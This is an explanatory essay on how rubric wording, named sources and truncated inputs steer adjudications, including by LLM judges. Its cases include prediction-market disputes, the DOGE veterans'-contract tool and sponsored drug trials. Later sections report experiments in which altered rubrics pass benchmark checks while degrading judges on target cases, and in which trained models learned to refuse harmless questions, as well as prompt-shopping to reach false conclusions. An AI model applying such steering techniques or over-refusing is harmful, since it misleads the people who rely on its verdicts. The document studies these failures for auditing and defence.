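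She ruled for the scholars and their associations on 7 May 2026, according to the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. She found that the terminations violated constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority over the grants. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reports that she permanently blocked the government from enforcing the terminations. Her ruling is a trial-court decision, so it doesn't bind other courts.

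Her reasoning about responsibility could also apply to private authors, but the legal grounds mostly couldn't. The First Amendment restrains governments, and UBH lost because it was a fiduciary. The general contractor in the conduit dispute is neither a government nor a fiduciary, so a subcontractor who proved that the contractor's rubric was slanted would still need another legal ground to challenge it.

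### A minimum relative risk

Sometimes an interested party proposes a threshold for others to use. At the end of 1992, the US Environmental Protection Agency concluded that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer. *Constructing "Sound Science" and "Good Epidemiology"* (Ong and Glantz, 2001) uses the tobacco industry's internal documents to trace its response. Philip Morris had lawyers and public relations firms develop a campaign for "sound science" in the United States and Europe. The company recruited other industries, partly to hide its own role. In Europe, the campaign promoted a code of "good epidemiological practices".

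Such codes usually contain much that is unobjectionable, such as writing a protocol in advance and keeping the data, but Philip Morris also wanted a minimum relative risk. Relative risk is the rate of a disease among people exposed to something, divided by the rate among people who aren't. The company preferred a minimum of 2, so exposure would have to double the risk before anyone treated a finding as evidence of harm. The agency estimated a relative risk of about 1.2 for American non-smokers married to smokers.

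Under that rule, no amount of research could have established that secondhand smoke is harmful. A larger study makes an estimate more precise, but if the true figure is 1.2, the estimate will only settle closer to 1.2. The rule mentions neither tobacco nor any company, and it applies equally to every substance. It would still have helped Philip Morris, because the company already knew roughly what the figure for its product was.

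There are good reasons for caution about small relative risks. People who live with smokers may differ from other people in diet or income, and some who say they have never smoked are former smokers. Biases like these could produce a relative risk of 1.2 more easily than one of 10. Researchers usually measure such biases and correct for them, but a fixed minimum relative risk excludes a weak finding whether or not they have done so.

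A court deciding whether secondhand smoke probably caused a particular person's cancer might have a legitimate reason to require a relative risk above 2. If exposure multiplies the risk by *R*, roughly (*R* − 1)/*R* of the cases among exposed people would not otherwise have occurred. That share is one half when *R* is 2 and one sixth when *R* is 1.2. A regulator deciding whether smoke causes cancer at all has no such reason to require a figure above 2. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that secondhand smoke caused about 3,000 lung-cancer deaths a year among American non-smokers, and a regulator using a cut-off of 2 would have disregarded them.

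### Drafting patterns the cases share

An undefined term leaves the judge to choose a meaning, and that choice could favour either side. The term becomes one-sided when the rubric also lets any meaning suffice, as "at all" did. Suppose DEI has five plausible meanings, and each independently fits 15% of grants. A rubric that picked one meaning would flag 15% of the grants, while one satisfied by any of the five would flag 56%.

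Added conditions make an outcome harder to reach. UBH's guidelines required a patient to meet every criterion on a common list, then further criteria for the level of care she wanted. If a deserving patient has a 95% chance of meeting each criterion, and the chances are independent, she has only about a 60% chance of meeting all ten in a list of ten. Each criterion could look sensible to a reviewer who considered it alone. The ASAM criteria instead have clinicians assess six aspects of a patient's situation and weigh them together, so a serious problem in one can outweigh a mild one in another.

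Rubric authors can also hold the two sides to different standards. UBH did this with the words "effectively" and "safely managed", and the tobacco campaign's cut-off required a large effect before anyone could find harm, but didn't require similar proof of safety. At the humanities endowment, the procedure treated the two sides differently. Fox ran a second check on grants the staff had cleared, but DOGE gave no comparable second chance to grants the staff had flagged, so the second check could only add cancellations. If each check wrongly flags 10% of the grants that should be cleared, and the errors are independent, the two together wrongly flag 19%.

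Default rules can tilt a rubric too. When it is unclear which level of treatment a patient needs, accepted practice in mental health is to choose the more intensive one. This is because patients who receive too little care do worse, while, as two of UBH's own doctors had written in an article, research hasn't found that too much care leads to worse outcomes. But the district court found that the company's guidelines pushed patients towards less intensive care wherever the move was safe, even if it was likely to be less effective.

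### Self-interest or carelessness

All of these patterns can arise by accident. People write vague prompts in a hurry, and committees add conditions over the years without checking their combined effect. A rubric is steered if its wording shifts verdicts towards its author's interest, even unintentionally, and a claimant may lose just as badly either way. Intent still matters for blame and for predicting whether the author will fix the wording when somebody points out the problem.

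The evidence that UBH acted out of self-interest is strong for the process as a whole. The emails about finance approval and the repeated refusal to adopt the ASAM criteria are difficult to read any other way. The evidence is weaker for individual phrases. When the judge asked why two neighbouring criteria used "effectively" and "safely managed", a senior company doctor answered that he hadn't picked the words and that the company hadn't thought it through in that way. He may have been telling the truth about that phrase. The district court found both disloyalty and a lack of care, and didn't try to determine which wording resulted from which.

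The humanities case is nearly the reverse. Nobody disputes that DOGE wanted to cancel grants, and Fox testified that he was looking for more of them to put on the "road to termination". But it doesn't follow that he left DEI undefined as a trick. Someone planning a trick would probably have kept Roman law and the Boston Pops off the list, since those entries made the process look absurd in court. Haste and indifference explain them better. Intent is less open to dispute in the tobacco campaign, because internal documents show that Philip Morris wanted the cut-off for its effect on findings about secondhand smoke.

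Errors that mostly favour one side are some evidence of intent, because careless drafting should sometimes favour the other. The district court reasoned partly in this way, taking the large number of restrictive provisions as a sign that money had influenced the guidelines. But patients had no reason to challenge provisions that were too generous, so a lawsuit would tend to turn up errors in one direction even if the drafting had only been careless.

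The author's response to a warning is better evidence. A psychiatrist on UBH's advisory committee wrote that he was very concerned about the overemphasis on "why now" treatment. The company's working group discussed his comments and kept the language for 2016. McDonald told DOGE that some of its rationales didn't support the cancellations, and DOGE went ahead. In both cases the wording might have begun as a mistake, but the author could have corrected it after the warning and chose to keep the verdicts it produced.

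## How does the choice of sources decide a case?

The subcontractor lost the conduit claim partly because the judge could read the site log but not her emails. Whoever writes the rubric can steer a verdict without changing the criteria or the pass mark, by naming the source that settles the question, excluding sources that might contradict it, or letting the judge read only part of the record.

Prediction markets are useful for studying named sources because the contract states its source publicly and money depends on the answer. On Polymarket, one of the largest of these markets, somebody proposes a result after the event, and it stands unless another user challenges it. Holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on challenged results, sometimes including ones they have bet on. At Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, a staff member decides, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. People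 rather than LLMs settled the markets described here, but they worked from the kind of written instructions an LLM judge would receive.

### Venezuela's election

In July 2024 Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, ran for re-election against Edmundo González. Polymarket's contract named "official information from Venezuela" as the primary source, but added that "a consensus of credible reporting will also suffice". While the market was still in dispute, the blog post *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* (2024) pointed out that this wording didn't make clear what should happen if the two sources conflicted.

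The sources conflicted immediately. The National Electoral Council, which GZERO Media's *Who actually won in Venezuela?* describes as aligned with Maduro, declared him the winner with about 51% of the vote. The opposition published what it said were more than 24,000 voting receipts showing a clear win for González. The Carter Center (2025), which had sent observers, reported that the council still hadn't published results by polling station, and concluded that the election failed international standards. Maduro's odds on Polymarket rose to 95% after the official announcement, according to Rekt News' *Hedging Bets*, but on 5 August the UMA holders awarded the roughly $6 million market to González.

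Two other forecasting sites had written their own rules for the same election:

| Site | Source named in the rule | Winner under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Official information, though a consensus of credible reporting also suffices | González |
| Metaculus | The electoral council's official results "or other credible sources" | Maduro |
| Manifold | The electoral council's declaration | Maduro |

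Manifold's rule left nothing to interpret. The other two rules closely resemble each other but produced opposite answers, so the choice of source can't fully explain the difference. Whoever applied the rule also had to decide which of its two sources prevailed. The blog post's author would probably have chosen Maduro, because of the word "primary". But even "official information" didn't specify which part of the government counted. After the 2018 election, Venezuela's National Assembly rejected Maduro's victory and backed somebody else as president.

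Polymarket chose the sources, and there is no evidence that it stood to gain from either candidate's victory. Official results are the obvious source for most elections, but this contract relied first on a government to report whether it had lost, so the source had a stake in the answer. An author with no interest in a case can therefore still bring in someone else's interest through the choice of source.

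For the US presidential election that November, Polymarket named three news organisations instead. Fortune (2024) reported that the Associated Press, Fox and NBC all had to call the race for the same candidate, and that if they never did, the market would pay out on whoever was inaugurated. That fallback wouldn't have solved the problem in Venezuela, because Maduro's inauguration the following January showed that he held power but not that he had won the vote.

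### A website and a war map

A case can be decided wrongly even when its source has no stake in the outcome. In November 2025 traders bet on when the US government shutdown would end, and the contract relied on the website of the Office of Personnel Management, the federal personnel agency. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the agency didn't update its website until the 13th, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, describes this in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*. The market's operator presumably chose the website, and Hall gives no evidence that the operator or anyone at the agency had a stake in the date.

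The rule is easy to defend because a government website gives a clear answer and avoids an argument over whether a shutdown ends when the president signs a bill or when offices reopen. But it also made the outcome depend on a web page rather than on the government itself. Kalshi's rule for bets on the size of the 2025 Oscars audience similarly relied on the figures a major news source published. The New York Times printed a number within minutes of the ceremony, without calling it preliminary, and a higher one the next day. Kalshi paid out on the first number.

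In the Ukraine case, somebody appears to have changed the source itself. Polymarket offered bets on whether Russia would capture an intersection in the town of Myrnohrad by 15 November 2025. The contract, which the trade-tracking site Struct reproduces, relied on a map by the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington. Red shading on any part of the intersection counted as capture. The contract allowed a rival map, DeepStateMap, only if the institute's map became unavailable, and news reports only if both maps disappeared permanently.

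Shortly before the market closed, somebody, apparently on the institute's staff, extended the red area over the intersection, although there was no sign that Russian troops had taken it. Polymarket paid those who had bet "yes", some of whom stood to make a profit of up to 33,000%, and by the next morning the red was gone. The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) called the edit "unauthorized and unapproved" and apologised. The institute then removed a researcher's name from its website. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* cites a source who said the institute had fired him, but the institute didn't confirm this. It isn't publicly known whether the person who made the edit had bet on the market.

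Polymarket chose this source too, and again it had no known stake in the answer. The institute said it "emphatically" did not consent to the use of its maps for betting, and the makers of DeepStateMap also objected, according to Meduza (2025). A mapmaker who never agreed to settle bets has little reason to guard against bettors. Once the contract named the map, anyone who could edit the map had a possible reason to falsify it.

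As a safeguard, the contract excluded "temporary glitches or errors" in the map. But a judge needs other evidence to distinguish an error from a Russian advance, and the contract provided none while the map was online. An LLM following these instructions would have seen a red intersection and answered "yes".

Excluding rival sources can affect the outcome even if nobody tampers with the map. On 29 October, just before another market closed, the institute's map showed Russian forces controlling a railway in Kupiansk, while DeepStateMap and a third map did not. Some traders suspected cheating. The mapmakers may have disagreed about a front line that is hard to locate, but the choice of map would still have decided who got paid.

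Under a later contract about the town of Chasiv Yar, red shading counts only if it lasts through the institute's next full daily update. The Myrnohrad edit would not have counted under that rule. The contract still excludes rival maps as long as the institute's map is available, according to the Struct copy.

Hall proposes that LLM judges settle such markets, with the model and prompt fixed before trading begins. Traders couldn't bribe the judge, but Hall acknowledges that they could still try to plant false stories in the sources the prompt names.

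### The top AI model

If a rubric names no source, whoever applies it can choose one after seeing what each source shows. Kalshi ran a market on which AI model would be "top-ranked" on 30 April 2026, but its rule didn't specify a ranking. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) note that the plausible leaderboards can disagree on a given day, so Kalshi's choice among them would determine who won. They kept their automated trading program out of the market for that reason.

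Nothing suggests that Kalshi cared which model came first. Gu and colleagues, one of whom works for Kalshi's research arm, attribute such gaps to the industry being new. They contacted Kalshi about contracts like this one, and later versions name the LM Arena leaderboard.

An AI company running the same contest could gain a lot by leaving the leaderboard unspecified. Suppose its model has a 30% chance of topping each of four leaderboards. If the company has to name one in advance, it has a 30% chance of winning. If it can choose afterwards, and the leaderboards are independent, it has a 76% chance. Real leaderboards often agree, so the true advantage would be smaller, but it would disappear only if they always agreed.

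### Named sources and disputes

One study of how contract terms relate to disputes covers 802,863 settled Polymarket contracts, listed between January 2023 and May 2026. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, could check 529,408 of them for disputes and found 1,634, or 0.31%. The rate varied widely with the type of source:

| What settles the contract | Contracts | Share disputed |
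|---|---|---|
| Automatic price feed on a blockchain | 3,907 | 0.08% |
| Official sports source | 212,163 | 0.15% |
| Financial-market data feed | 13,128 | 0.26% |
| The contract's own description | 126,708 | 0.66% |
| No identifiable source | 12,746 | 1.01% |
| Entertainment-industry reference, such as a box-office tracker | 475 | 3.79% |

The last rate is based on only 18 disputes. After adjusting for topic and date, Mahrous and Di Pietro found that the odds of a dispute were 4.9 times as high for contracts with no identifiable source as for those settled by a mechanical feed (confidence interval 3.3 to 7.5).

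To study wording separately, Mahrous and Di Pietro compared each disputed contract with up to four undisputed ones on the same topic, from the same quarter and with the same type of source. Each additional school grade of reading difficulty was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute. Contracts with a clause for unusual cases, such as a postponed event, had 3.8 times the odds of those without one. Such clauses probably do not cause disputes. The researchers think contract writers add them when they expect trouble, and among contracts that had one, those covering more contingencies had fewer disputes. All of these figures are associations, because contract writers choose the source and the wording together, with the subject in mind.

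*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) tested whether four LLMs could use the rules and timestamps of Polymarket events to predict which would end in a dispute. The rules only weakly predicted disputes. Across 558 dispute events, the quality of the wording did not seem decisive, and most disputes seemed to come from developments outside the contract, such as conflicting reports or a delay in official confirmation.

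The two findings are compatible because the type of source helps separate riskier groups of contracts from safer ones but can't be used to identify which individual contract will go wrong. Even among the 5% of contracts that Mahrous and Di Pietro's model rated riskiest, only about 1.7% ended in a dispute.

Neither study measured steering, and a low dispute rate is weak evidence that a source is fair. Manifold's rule for Venezuela was clear enough to prevent most arguments because it let a council aligned with one candidate name the winner. An interested author would do best to choose a source that is precise, easy to check and reliably favors its side, and a contract built on it would probably attract few disputes.

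### The first 10,000 characters

Contract traders can at least see which source a market uses, but people affected by an AI adjudicator may not know how much of a document it read. In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for DOGE, built a tool to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The department runs hospitals and clinics for veterans. ProPublica obtained the code and found that the tool had flagged more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", Lavingia's word for ones to cut.

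The model saw only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. Lavingia told ProPublica that he had to use an older model because the department already had a contract for it. He instructed the model to spare work that directly supported patient care, but his prompt didn't define "core medical/benefits" or explain what made a consultant necessary. The model flagged internet service for the department's offices as too far removed from clinical care and as something staff could probably provide themselves.

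It also flagged a contract for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model had recorded every field as "not found" but still recommended cancellation, "without evidence that it involves essential medical procedures or direct clinical support". Further on, the contract described the lifts as critical safety devices.

Cutting a document short favours the side that doesn't have to prove anything. Under the patient-care test, a contract needed evidence in its favour to survive, so leaving out the later pages could only make cancellation more likely. The same prompt also told the model to flag contracts related to diversity, equity and inclusion. This test needed evidence for cancelling a contract, and the model flagged very few on that ground. Procurement experts told ProPublica that information of this kind rarely appears in the first few pages. The same limit,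 applied to every contract, therefore made cancellation more likely under the first test and less likely under the second.

DOGE wanted to cut spending, but there is no evidence that Lavingia stood to gain personally, and the character limit appears to have been a technical compromise. DOGE's aim is more likely to have influenced his revisions. ProPublica found that every clarification he had added in response to past errors dealt with cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Lavingia thought one set of additions probably followed a colleague's complaint that the tool wasn't aggressive enough.

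Lavingia admitted that the tool made mistakes and said he would never recommend that anybody simply follow its output. He also said no contract ended "without human review". The department said its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed contracts several times before cancelling any. ProPublica identified at least two dozen cancelled contracts on the tool's list, but that doesn't show that the tool caused the cancellations. The department hasn't released enough information to tell whether it did.

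How many errors the review corrected would depend on what the reviewers read. A reviewer with the whole ceiling-lift contract could have caught the error easily, while one who saw only the model's explanation would have had little reason to doubt it. Some staff told ProPublica they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, the department had required staff to defend threatened contracts in no more than 255 characters, sometimes within hours. It is unknown whether the people who reviewed his list worked under similar limits.

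### Sponsored drug trials

An interested party sometimes shapes a source before anyone writes it into the rubric. Suppose an insurer tells an LLM judge to decide which antipsychotic drug to cover first, relying only on randomised trials that compare the drugs directly. Drug companies pay for many of those trials and usually have a say in the design of the ones they pay for, so they can influence the decision even though the rule looks strict and neutral.

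*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) examined head-to-head trials of newer antipsychotics. Drug companies sponsored 33 of the 42 reports, and in 90% of those 33 the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs could reach opposite conclusions when different companies paid for them. This is how the three claims in the title arose, which can't all be true if "beats" means that one drug is better overall.

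The companies could have got these results without inventing data. A sponsor can choose a rival drug that its own product is likely to beat, test the rival at a dose too low to work well, or raise the rival's dose so quickly that patients suffer more side effects. It can also admit the kinds of patients who tend to do better on its own drug, or emphasise the most flattering outcome in the summary. Heres and colleagues identified doses, entry criteria, statistical methods and reporting as possible sources of bias, but their analysis was exploratory and didn't measure how much each contributed. Companies may also have run mainly the trials they expected to win, or left unfavourable ones unpublished.

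An LLM judge that read only the summaries would probably repeat the sponsors' conclusions. With the full reports, it could also check the doses and the choice of patients if the rubric required it. It still couldn't compare the sponsor's drug with a rival that no company had chosen to test.

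## How far have rubric changes moved LLM judges in experiments?

Researchers can measure a rubric's effect on an LLM judge by keeping the cases and the model fixed, changing the rubric, and counting the verdicts that change. Nobody could go back and have United Behavioral Health's reviewers decide the same requests under different guidelines.

### Strict and lenient wording

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested LLMs that judge whether an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, has broken a safety policy. They wrote a strict and a lenient version of the policy, both covering the same risks. The strict version used phrases such as "must not" and "any violation", while the lenient one used phrases such as "should avoid" and "clear and significant violations". Switching from strict to lenient changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts,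 depending on the judge, and nearly all the changes were from unsafe to safe.

Those percentages are probably too high for ordinary cases, because the researchers deliberately oversampled ambiguous ones, which made up half of their sample from the main dataset but only about 10% of the dataset itself. The changes give an idea of how much a rubric's author can gain from a few words, though they aren't errors, since a judge should respond when somebody relaxes the threshold.

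Weng and colleagues also rewrote the policy without changing its meaning, for example by moving an exception out of a sentence and into a section at the front. Three annotators confirmed that each rewrite was equivalent. For one judge, these rewrites changed 9.1% of verdicts on top of those that change when the judge gets the same prompt again. A policy's author could therefore gain a little by trying several equivalent wordings and keeping the most favourable, even if no reader could find a difference in meaning.

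The four judges in the main experiment were small, cheap models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable model and the newest judge in this section's experiments, showed no such excess. Judges may therefore become less sensitive to meaningless rewording as they improve, but they will probably remain sensitive to the threshold, because a better judge should follow a strict or lenient policy at least as faithfully.

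Two other experiments also found that judges' answers can change when their instructions are rephrased without changing the meaning. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the numbering of a scale, so that 1 rather than 5 meant "excellent", and then converted the scores back. When GPT-4o mini graded news summaries, its scores under the two numberings matched 65% of the time, compared with 90% for two runs under the same numbering. For the newer GPT-5.4, the figures were closer, at 82% and 86%. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges and found that rewording the request lowered their agreement with themselves on all four tasks. Both experiments measured instability rather than steering, because neither tracked whether the changes favoured anyone.

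### Passing the test set and failing elsewhere

An organisation would normally check a new rubric against reference verdicts, made by people it trusts, before adopting it. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a rubric can pass that check and still lead the judge to wrong verdicts on the cases it is meant for. They call this failure rubric-induced preference drift.

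The definition compares an original rubric *R* with an altered rubric *R′*. Let *A*(*R*, *D*) be the share of cases in dataset *D* on which the judge, following *R*, agrees with the reference verdicts. Drift occurs when both of these hold:

- On the benchmark, *A*(*R′*, benchmark) − *A*(*R*, benchmark) ≥ −ε
- On the target cases, *A*(*R′*, target) < *A*(*R*, target) − τ

Here ε is a small tolerance and τ is a positive margin. In words, agreement does not fall much on the test set but falls by more than τ on later cases.

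For example, suppose the general contractor tests the conduit rubric on 100 past claims, of which only two rest on a spoken order. Defining "ordered" as a signed change order can alter at most two verdicts in the test. If 30 of the next 100 claims rest on spoken orders, the same definition can alter up to 30 verdicts.

Ding and colleagues used pairs of chatbot answers in which people had already chosen the better one, so random guessing would be right half the time. In each experiment, one dataset served as the benchmark and another as the target. The main judge was Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized Chinese model. The table gives its accuracy on 1,000 fresh cases from each dataset under the original and altered rubrics.

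| Quality judged | Benchmark | Target | Benchmark accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena, real-world questions | 72.8% → 73.2% | 61.9% → 52.4% |
| Helpfulness | UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena, creative writing | 72.8% → 72.1% | 59.1% → 54.5% |
| Harmlessness | PKU-SafeRLHF | RMB | 68.6% → 70.6% | 82.6% → 54.7% |
| Harmlessness | Anthropic's hh-rlhf | PKU-SafeRLHF | 67.4% → 69.1% | 69.8% → 62.7% |

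When RMB was the target, the altered rubric would have looked like an improvement to anyone who checked only the benchmark. But on the target cases, at least 279 of the 1,000 verdicts went from right to wrong, leaving the judge not much more accurate than chance.

That case is an outlier. In three further experiments with the same judge, target accuracy fell by 3.9, 3.2 and 1.6 points, and the median fall across all seven experiments was 4.6 points. The 1.6-point fall came from the same two datasets as the largest fall, with the test set and target swapped, so the size of the fall depends heavily on how the test set differs from the target. Each accuracy figure is uncertain by up to about three points either way, so the smallest falls could be chance.

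The altered rubrics look ordinary. One favoured direct answers and penalised extra context unless the user had asked for it, a rule that a reviewer would have had little reason to object to. In one test case, a user asked how a startup founder might describe their work at a party. People had preferred an answer that offered two versions and a comment on tone. The judge preferred it too under the original rubric, which mentioned depth and level of detail, but chose the shorter answer under the altered one.

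Human reviewers and two LLMs tended to prefer the altered rubrics when Ding and colleagues asked them to compare these with the originals without knowing which was which. This evidence is suggestive but thin, because each LLM, and the human reviewers together, made only 30 evaluations per comparison. One of the LLMs, DeepSeek-V3, had also worded the altered rubrics and may have favoured its own style.

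*When Rubrics Backfire*, a conference version of the work, presents drift as something that natural-looking refinements can cause, which suggests it could happen without anyone intending it. The experiments only partly support this. When the researchers revised rubrics purely to do well on the benchmark, target accuracy fell by 4.7, 1.5 and 0.9 points in three of the four experiments in the table, and rose by 2.4 points in the fourth, where RMB was the target. Ordinary tuning can evidently do some harm, but the 27.9-point fall came from rubrics written to cause it.

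The experimental setting also differs greatly from a dispute. Nobody stood to lose money, no opposing party argued about the criteria, and the answers counted as correct were people's preferences between chatbot replies, on which reasonable people differ. The judges were mid-sized or older models, well behind the best of late 2026. These results don't show whether a stronger judge would drift further because it applies an altered rubric more faithfully, or drift less because it is better at recognising when a rule doesn't suit a case.

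### Other judges, and models trained on the verdicts

A rubric's author doesn't necessarily need to know which model will apply it. Ding and colleagues gave the rubrics written for Qwen3-14B, unchanged, to two other judges. With RMB as the target, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 60.5% for Google's Gemma 3 27B and from 73.1% to 54.3% for DeepSeek-V3. In the other three experiments it fell by 2 to 7 points, while benchmark accuracy never dropped by more than 1.5 points.

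Transfer was less reliable in a repeat that started from a smaller Gemma model. With those rubrics, DeepSeek-V3 lost about 8 or 9 points on the helpfulness targets but only 4 and 1 on the harmlessness ones. An author who drafts a rubric against one model can't be sure it will steer another, although the odds are often good.

AI developers use judges' picks to train other models, so the researchers also tested how the rubric affects models trained this way. Qwen3-14B labelled 20,000 pairs of answers per dataset under each rubric, and the researchers trained small models on the labels. DeepSeek-V3 then compared the trained models' answers. If the rubric made no difference, models trained under the altered rubric would win about 50% of the comparisons. The table shows the actual win rates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained under the altered rubric.

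| Training data | Test questions | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | Target | 40.2% | 41.7% |
| Benchmark only | Benchmark | 43.1% | 33.7% |
| Both | Target | 43.0% | 34.1% |
| Both | Benchmark | 39.7% | 23.9% |

The benchmark rows are surprising because the altered rubrics had passed validation on the same kind of data. A judge can make as many mistakes as before but different ones, and if the new mistakes are biased in one direction, a model trained on the judge's labels can learn that bias. In the harmlessness experiments, the altered rubric treated not engaging as the safest course, and the trained model began refusing harmless questions or answering them very briefly.

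Chen and colleagues warn that replacing the rubric afterwards doesn't undo this. That is true of a model that has already finished training, but the experiments don't show whether further training on better labels would repair it.

### Partial remedies

Ding and colleagues tried several common safeguards on the altered rubrics. They showed the judge two or four worked examples with correct verdicts. They took a majority vote among Qwen3-14B, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek-V3. They required a rubric to keep its accuracy on another benchmark. The table shows how many points of target accuracy were still lost with each safeguard, compared with Qwen3-14B under the original rubric.

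| Target | No safeguard | Worked examples | Majority vote | Extra benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world questions | 9.5 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| RMB | 27.9 | 25.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

Having the three judges vote helped little because they all followed the same rubric and so tended to make mistakes on the same cases. Worked examples sometimes lowered accuracy. With two examples, Gemma's accuracy on real-world questions fell from 58.3% to 51.2%.

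The extra benchmark was the most effective safeguard in three of the experiments but gave no protection in the one with the largest loss. In that experiment, the altered rubric beat the original on both benchmarks, scoring 70.6% against 68.6% on one and 89.2% against 86.9% on the other, while target accuracy fell sharply. The researchers wrote the altered rubrics without regard to the extra benchmark. An author who knew about it in advance could write a rubric with both benchmarks in mind, so the protection may be weaker in practice than it appears in the table. None of the safeguards compared verdicts with trusted ones on the target cases, which an auditor with access to those cases could do.

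### Trying many prompts and keeping one

An interested party may not need to write a slanted rubric. It can try several ordinary prompts and keep whichever gives the result it wants. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how far this can skew findings in social science, where researchers increasingly use LLMs to label texts. The paper defines "LLM hacking" as reaching a false conclusion because of the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether deliberately or by accident.

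One study collected 37 labelling tasks from published research, such as marking sentences in British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. It used these tasks to build 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. It had 18 models produce 13 million labels, using five to seven plausible prompts per task. For each hypothesis, it checked whether the LLM's labels led to the same conclusion as human labels, using the conventional 5% test of statistical significance.

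At least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference in 94.4% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%.

The number of attempts explains part of this. Testing eighteen models with five prompts each gives 90 tries per hypothesis, and if every try had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, at least one would succeed 99% of the time. But when Baumann and colleagues kept only seven of the strongest models, they could still find false positives for 69.7% of the hypotheses with no real difference. A reviewer who insisted on a good model would therefore still leave the author most of these opportunities.

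Another result from the same research seems to contradict the finding that choosing among prompts has a large effect. In a statistical analysis of what predicts errors, prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the variance the analysis could explain, which was only about 15% of the total.

One reason is that the analysis recorded only whether a prompt included examples and whether it was brief or detailed, not its exact wording. The more important reason is that an average doesn't show which conclusions are wrong. Suppose five prompts each lead to a false conclusion for 30% of hypotheses. The error rate is the same for every prompt, so the choice of prompt explains none of the variation. But if the errors are independent, at least one prompt leads to a false conclusion for about 83% of hypotheses. An author who can see the results before choosing a prompt needs only one that gives a favourable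 result.

These experiments concern conclusions drawn from many texts together, so they apply more to an AI company that wants to announce its chatbot is safer than a rival's than to a contractor trying to defeat one claim. The contractor has to settle on its rubric before the dispute arises, although it could first try out several versions on old claims.

Honest researchers can also reach false conclusions. With the best models, the average risk was about 31%, counting false positives and missed or reversed effects equally. On one task, a model that scored 96% on a standard accuracy measure still led to the wrong conclusion 16% of the time. The risk was no lower on tasks where human labellers agreed closely, so an LLM may apply a criterion with bias even when people find it clear.

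A modest amount of human labelling helped considerably. The false-positive rate was around 10% when Baumann and colleagues discarded the LLM's labels and relied on 100 human ones, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and LLM labels without a statistical correction. Some corrections brought the rate down to the intended 5% with the same 100 human labels, but the share of real differences they missed rose by as much as 60 percentage points. Even with 1,000 human labels and no LLM, the overall risk was about 20%.

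Collecting 100 labels from people with no stake in the result would make it much harder for a rubric author to invent a difference, but would do little to stop one from hiding a real difference. A company might want to do this to report that its product is no more dangerous than its competitors'.

The strongest model in the experiment was GPT-4o, which is now old, and larger models made errors less often. The researchers also dropped texts on which the human labellers disagreed, which made the remaining labels more reliable but removed many of the arguable cases where a prompt's wording might matter most.

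### When judges barely respond to the rubric

Some experiments suggest that the details of a rubric have little effect. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025) gave LLM judges increasingly detailed instructions and compared their scores with human ratings on 34 criteria. When GPT-4 Turbo was asked only to rate quality, its scores correlated with people's at 0.41. Naming the criterion, such as "logicality", raised the correlation to 0.47, and adding a full rubric, with a definition and a description of every score, left it unchanged. Averaged across the criteria, full rubrics improved agreement with people by at most about 4%.

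This is good evidence that a capable model already has a workable idea of what coherence or fluency means. It is weaker evidence about rubrics written by interested parties, because the rubrics in the experiment described ordinary notions of quality that the judges mostly shared. The general contractor's rubric deliberately departs from the ordinary meaning of "ordered". Murugadoss and colleagues did not test instructions that contradict the model's own judgement, and left that for future research.

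Correlation also fails to detect some kinds of steering. If a rubric led the judge to take one point off every answer, the correlation with human ratings would not change, but more answers would fall below a fixed pass mark.

Full rubrics helped with some criteria more than the average suggests, especially unusual ones such as whether a story is surprising or shows empathy. For harmlessness, the correlation rose from 0.49 with a generic request to 0.75 with the criterion's name and 0.93 with the full rubric. Ding and colleagues' largest effect also concerned harmlessness, so judges may depend more on written instructions for that criterion. But a crude measure that used no instructions reached 1.00 on the data behind those three correlations, which suggests that there were very few examples.

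*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that reversing a rubric usually didn't reverse the judge's verdict. The researchers took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of medical questions with detailed grading criteria, and reversed the meaning of the criteria while keeping the conversations and answers the same. A judge that followed the rubric should have reversed its verdict every time, but it did so in only 16.8% of pairs with the Gemma model's answers and 32.2% with Llama's. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may not have been true opposites, although the researchers checked them by hand.

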